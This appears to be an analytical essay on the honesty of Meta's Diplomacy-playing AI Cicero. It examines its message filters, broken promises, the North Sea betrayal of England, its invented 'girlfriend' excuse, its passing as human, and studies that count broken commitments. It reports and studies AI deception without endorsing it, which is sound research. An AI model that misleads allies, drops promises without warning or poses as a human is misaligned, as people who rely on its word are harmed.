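Goff's account fits this design fairly well. Goff told Vice that Cicero had learned "not to volunteer information" without intent, whether the information was good or bad, but that "if you asked it a specific question it would usually give an honest answer." The reply to a direct question would naturally be about the planned move. The dialogue model receives the true plan as input, and the intent-correspondence filter should reject most false denials. The value filter might still replace a frank answer with an evasive one, which may be why Goff said "usually." However, this is one developer's impression, and nobody has published a count of how Cicero answered direct questions.

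Whether this withholding makes Cicero less honest depends partly on the definition of honesty. *Truth and Deception* (2026), an economics paper, uses "lying" only for untrue statements but notes that omission or selective emphasis can also mislead.

By that standard, Cicero's question to Russia about Norway is not a lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines lying more broadly to include a "lie by omission," where the sender deliberately leaves out key information without stating anything false. In its experiments, researchers could steer a language model toward or away from lies of omission and outright false statements separately, so an agent that avoids one may still commit the other.

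Under the broader definition, much depends on the word "deliberately." The scheduler never received the plan, so it could not keep quiet to hide it. The value filter comes closer to deliberate withholding, since it drops a message because of what the recipient would do after reading it. The critical essay *we need to talk about cicero* describes the team's "discretion" as strategic management of information and expresses doubt that an agent could practice it, play aggressively and still be fully honest.

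*What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) offers a more useful test for conversations, which is to compare a reply with what the other person asked. Giving part of the requested information while leaving out an important known fact is selective withholding, and not answering the question is evasion. If Russia asks where England's fleets are going and Cicero, playing England, mentions only Norway when it also plans another important move, it has withheld something. Cicero owes Russia much less if Russia hasn't asked, and Diplomacy players generally don't expect rivals to volunteer their plans of attack.

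An ally who is relying on an earlier promise has a stronger claim to be told when Cicero changes its plan. If Cicero promises support, then changes its mind and says nothing, it leaves the ally with a false belief that it created. Rock-paper-scissors is a poor analogy here because its players make no promises. Cicero can keep quiet about a planned attack and still fit the team's description of it as largely honest, but that description is much harder to reconcile with silence about a promise it no longer intends to keep.

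## How honest Cicero was in play

Cicero's developers described its honesty in stronger and weaker terms. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." In a 2022 Twitter post, Mike Lewis said that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that all its messages matched what it planned to do at the time, although "sometimes it changes its mind." Alexander Miller, another member of the team, said in the MetaAI_Official session that Cicero did not always follow through on what it had discussed, but did not "intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents." Goff agreed, saying it had only ever "lied" by accident.

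Lewis's version is too strong. According to the paper itself, Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, and others that got facts about the game wrong or made poor strategic sense. "Largely honest" allows for such errors. But all of these claims about its honesty concern the plan Cicero had when it wrote a message, and an ally mostly wants to know whether Cicero will keep its promises.

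### The league games

Cicero sent 5,277 messages during 72 hours of play in the online league. Its average score of 25.8% put it tenth among 83 players. Six of the nine players above it had played only one game. Only one of the 19 players with at least five games did better, averaging 35% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

These results show that Cicero played well, but they don't show how honest it was. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many of the 5,277 messages were true, or how many promises Cicero kept. The closest figure is the 2% of messages that contradicted their intent in test games with an early version. The rate of broken promises could be much higher, since Cicero could still change its plan after sending a message.

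The team could probably have estimated how often Cicero broke its promises by comparing the orders the intent model inferred from each message with Cicero's final orders. The team did have experts check messages for nonsense, and they marked 214 of 1,457 messages as nonsense in ten league games played before the final version entered. Brown and colleagues report that count but no similar one for broken promises.

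### Betrayals in the transcripts

The team published Cicero's conversations with the opponents who gave permission. Park and colleagues searched these transcripts and concluded that Cicero had become "an expert liar." They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. Under this definition, an AI system can deceive without having beliefs or desires. They also say an honest commitment must be sincere when made and must then be kept.

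Some of their examples fail only the second requirement. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then attack Austria.

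A change of plan could explain both betrayals, and Cicero's developers had already said that it changed its plans. Its explanation to Russia is weak evidence of what happened, because the dialogue model received planned orders but not the reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited Cicero's control over how it explained its actions. The model had learned from people what a player typically says after a stab, so the reason it gave Russia may have been true only by chance.

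### The promise to England

Park and colleagues' most serious example comes from the same game as the broken agreement with England. Cicero, playing France, asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, and they agreed to invade it. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. It then told Germany to go ahead and mentioned that England thought it had Cicero's support. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it planned the attack before it made the promise.

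The order of the messages doesn't quite prove this, because Cicero replanned after every message and used a separate machine for each conversation. The machine writing to England may briefly have planned to support England, even though Cicero had planned an attack before and returned to that plan afterwards. The promise would then have been sincere when Cicero sent it, but Cicero would have had to change its plan twice within a few minutes.

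A simpler explanation is that Cicero still planned to attack and the dialogue model didn't follow the plan. The model received all of Cicero's conversations, including the one with Germany, and had learned to imitate what people write. A person who has just arranged to attack England may well send England a reassuring lie. The intent was supposed to keep the model from copying such lies, but it didn't always work.

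The intent-correspondence filter may be especially poor at catching a lie like this. If people who plot with Germany and then reassure England usually attack anyway, the filter's model could have learned that the reassurance barely lowers the probability of an attack, and the filter would then let the message through.

The promise may also have referred to a later turn, which neither the planning module nor the filter covered. In that case, Cicero could have promised to defend England without having worked out whether it would.

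Knowing the intent behind the message to England would help decide between these explanations, but Park and colleagues argue only from the messages. Their word "premeditated" suggests that Cicero had worked out that it needed to deceive England. This is unlikely, because its planning module chose orders and had no way of planning a lie. The dialogue model could still have produced the same sequence of messages by imitating people who had planned their lies.

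Cicero's final message to Germany is harder to excuse. By then it clearly planned to attack, and it told Germany that England believed otherwise. Even if the promise had been sincere, Cicero was now taking advantage of it and had not told England that the plan had changed.

A later critic granted that Cicero might technically have changed its plan between all these messages, but considered this an absurd way to judge deception. People expect an intention to last more than a few seconds. If Cicero's plans can reverse that quickly, an accurate report of its current plan doesn't help England much. The critic also thought Park and colleagues went too far in requiring every promise to be kept, since people can reasonably withdraw from an agreement if they give warning, but Cicero gave England none.

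### Honest parts and a deceptive whole

Soon after Cicero's release, the writer Gwern called honesty "a system-level property" and argued that an agent could be honest in every message and still behave deceptively overall. An opponent who trusts Cicero may move into a position where Cicero gains by betraying them, and Cicero may then do so. Gwern suggested that training could have taught Cicero to favor statements that tend to create such opportunities, even if no part of it was designed to deceive.

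The suggestion about training doesn't fit Cicero well, since its training never rewarded messages for their effect on a game. But Cicero's parts could together produce much the same behavior without learning it. Suppose Cicero sincerely proposes that it and England both withdraw their fleets from the English Channel. England agrees, and Cicero plans again, now predicting that England will leave. If Cicero now values attacking the undefended coast sufficiently more than withdrawing, it attacks instead. Its proposal was truthful and it need not write to England again, but England still loses territory because it believed Cicero.

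Cicero didn't always take such opportunities. In the truce example from Bakhtin and colleagues, it withdrew its fleet as agreed. But its promises had little effect on its final orders, and checking each message against the current plan could not prevent this kind of betrayal.

### Playing as a human

Park and colleagues' best-known example is about a server failure, not a change of plans. Cicero went offline for ten minutes during a game, and when it came back, a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of the developers, had made the exchange public in 2022.

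Cicero's intents consist only of orders on the board, so no intent could have made this reply true or false. The dialogue model produced the sort of excuse a person might give. Park and colleagues say that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human and therefore more trustworthy. That is possible, but their definition requires deception to be systematic, and one invented excuse is weak evidence of that.

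The more systematic false belief was that Cicero was a person, and it resulted from how the team ran the experiment. WebDiplomacy told its users that the site took part in AI research and that some types of game included AI players, but the team did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing against an AI. An honest answer about the server failure would have revealed that Cicero was one.

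Brown and colleagues give two reasons for keeping this secret. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they thought telling players would make the results unfair, because people treat artificial agents differently. In earlier experiments without dialogue, several players had said they tried to identify the AI so they could attack it. After the league games, the team informed all participants and gave them a way to contact the researchers.

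During the games, no player sent a message suggesting that they had recognized Cicero as an AI, although one said in a chat after a game that one of its accounts might be a bot. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero went undetected partly because turns were short and people make mistakes similar to Cicero's.

These are good reasons for an experiment, but they limit what the team can claim about honesty, because Cicero's opponents assumed it was human when they decided whether to trust it. The same supplement mentions laws requiring bots to identify themselves as a possible safeguard against manipulation by conversational AI.

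### Games with players who knew

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* counts broken promises, though in a different setting. The researchers ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. They recruited the players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 per game and told them in advance that AI would be playing. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in the league. Cicero won 20 of the games.

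To find broken commitments, the researchers used a program that turned messages into a structured description of the moves they mentioned. If a player promised a move, or agreed to one that someone else had proposed, but did not include it in their final orders, the program counted a broken commitment.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
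| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Per message, Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke them to each other. Across the 24 games, Cicero filled 99 places and people filled 69. Each Cicero averaged about 205 messages per game, and each person about 107. Counting commitments to all recipients, each Cicero broke about 1.3 per game and each person about 1.4. Cicero's lower rate per message therefore mostly reflects the larger number of messages it sent.

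The program also made many mistakes. When the researchers checked it on a sample of about 4,800 messages, only about half of the cases it flagged were real (a precision of 0.51), and it missed 29% of the real ones (a recall of 0.71). Correcting for both errors would reduce the number of commitments Cicero broke to people from 53 to about 38, and the number people broke to each other from 35 to about 25. Cicero would still have the lower rate per message, but only if the program was equally accurate for Cicero and for people. It may not have been, since they write differently.

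The program could not detect many broken promises, such as a false offer of alliance, because it looked for specific moves and checked only the previous message for context. In one game, a person playing Italy deceived Cicero with such an offer, and the program missed it. It might also have missed Cicero's promise to defend England in the North Sea. The figures give a rough comparison of how often Cicero and people abandoned specific moves, and they suggest that Cicero was about as reliable as its opponents.

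### How honest Cicero seemed

The players did not find Cicero especially honest. They marked each message they received as true or a lie, and called 14.4% of Cicero's messages lies but only 7.1% of those from other people. In a survey, they also said that people communicated more openly than Cicero did.

The players' suspicions are poor evidence that Cicero lied. Players also marked their own lies as they sent them, so the researchers could check how well people detected each other's lies. People told each other 45 deliberate lies and suspected 162 of each other's messages, but only five of the suspected messages were deliberate lies. Cicero's messages had no such labels, and its contradictions and mistakes could easily have looked like lies.

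Knowing that AI was playing may also have made people more suspicious. They became good at spotting the AI players. The average F-score of their guesses rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game, where a score of 1 means identifying every AI player and wrongly accusing nobody.

People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. They marked 273 messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, about 5.3% of what they sent it, compared with about 2.0% of their messages to other people. The researchers suggest that players thought Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge. This is a problem for the argument that honesty earns loyalty, at least when people know they are playing against an AI. An honest player gains less from its reputation if others think they can lie to it without consequences.

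### Whether honest talk won games

The researchers also ran 180 games with seven copies of Cicero, three that could send messages and four that played without any. The three wrote normally in 60 games, could send only messages about moves in another 60, and sent random messages taken from old games in the remaining 60. They did best when they could send only messages about moves, but this gained them just 0.2 more supply centers than random messages did, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers.

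If random messages worked almost as well as Cicero's own, honesty can hardly explain why Cicero won, at least against copies of itself. But the interval includes a gain of nearly one center, which can matter a lot under the league's scoring. The experiment also doesn't show that conversation was useless, because sending random messages isn't the same as staying silent.

Meta's simulations suggest that conversation helped Cicero somewhat. Brown and colleagues tested a version that sent no messages and ignored any it received. Against six normal copies, it scored 10.5%, below the equal share of 14.3%. The benefit may have come mostly from reading other players' messages, because a normal Cicero that sent about four times as many messages scored only 15.7%. That is close enough to 14.3% that the difference could be chance.

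Games against copies of Cicero are also a poor test of whether honesty helps a player. Cicero did not explicitly judge whether a message was deceptive, and its estimate of a position's value did not depend on past conversations. A truthful player could therefore gain little lasting trust from it.

People can remember who kept their word, so games with people are a better test of whether honesty earns trust. In Cicero's 24 games with people, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before negotiation and counted a suggestion as adopted if the player then chose a suggested move that had not been in the plan. People adopted 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions and 21.1% of those from other people. If Cicero's honesty earned it unusual trust, that trust did not make people more willing to follow its advice than other people's, although many of them had probably worked out that Cicero was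 an AI.
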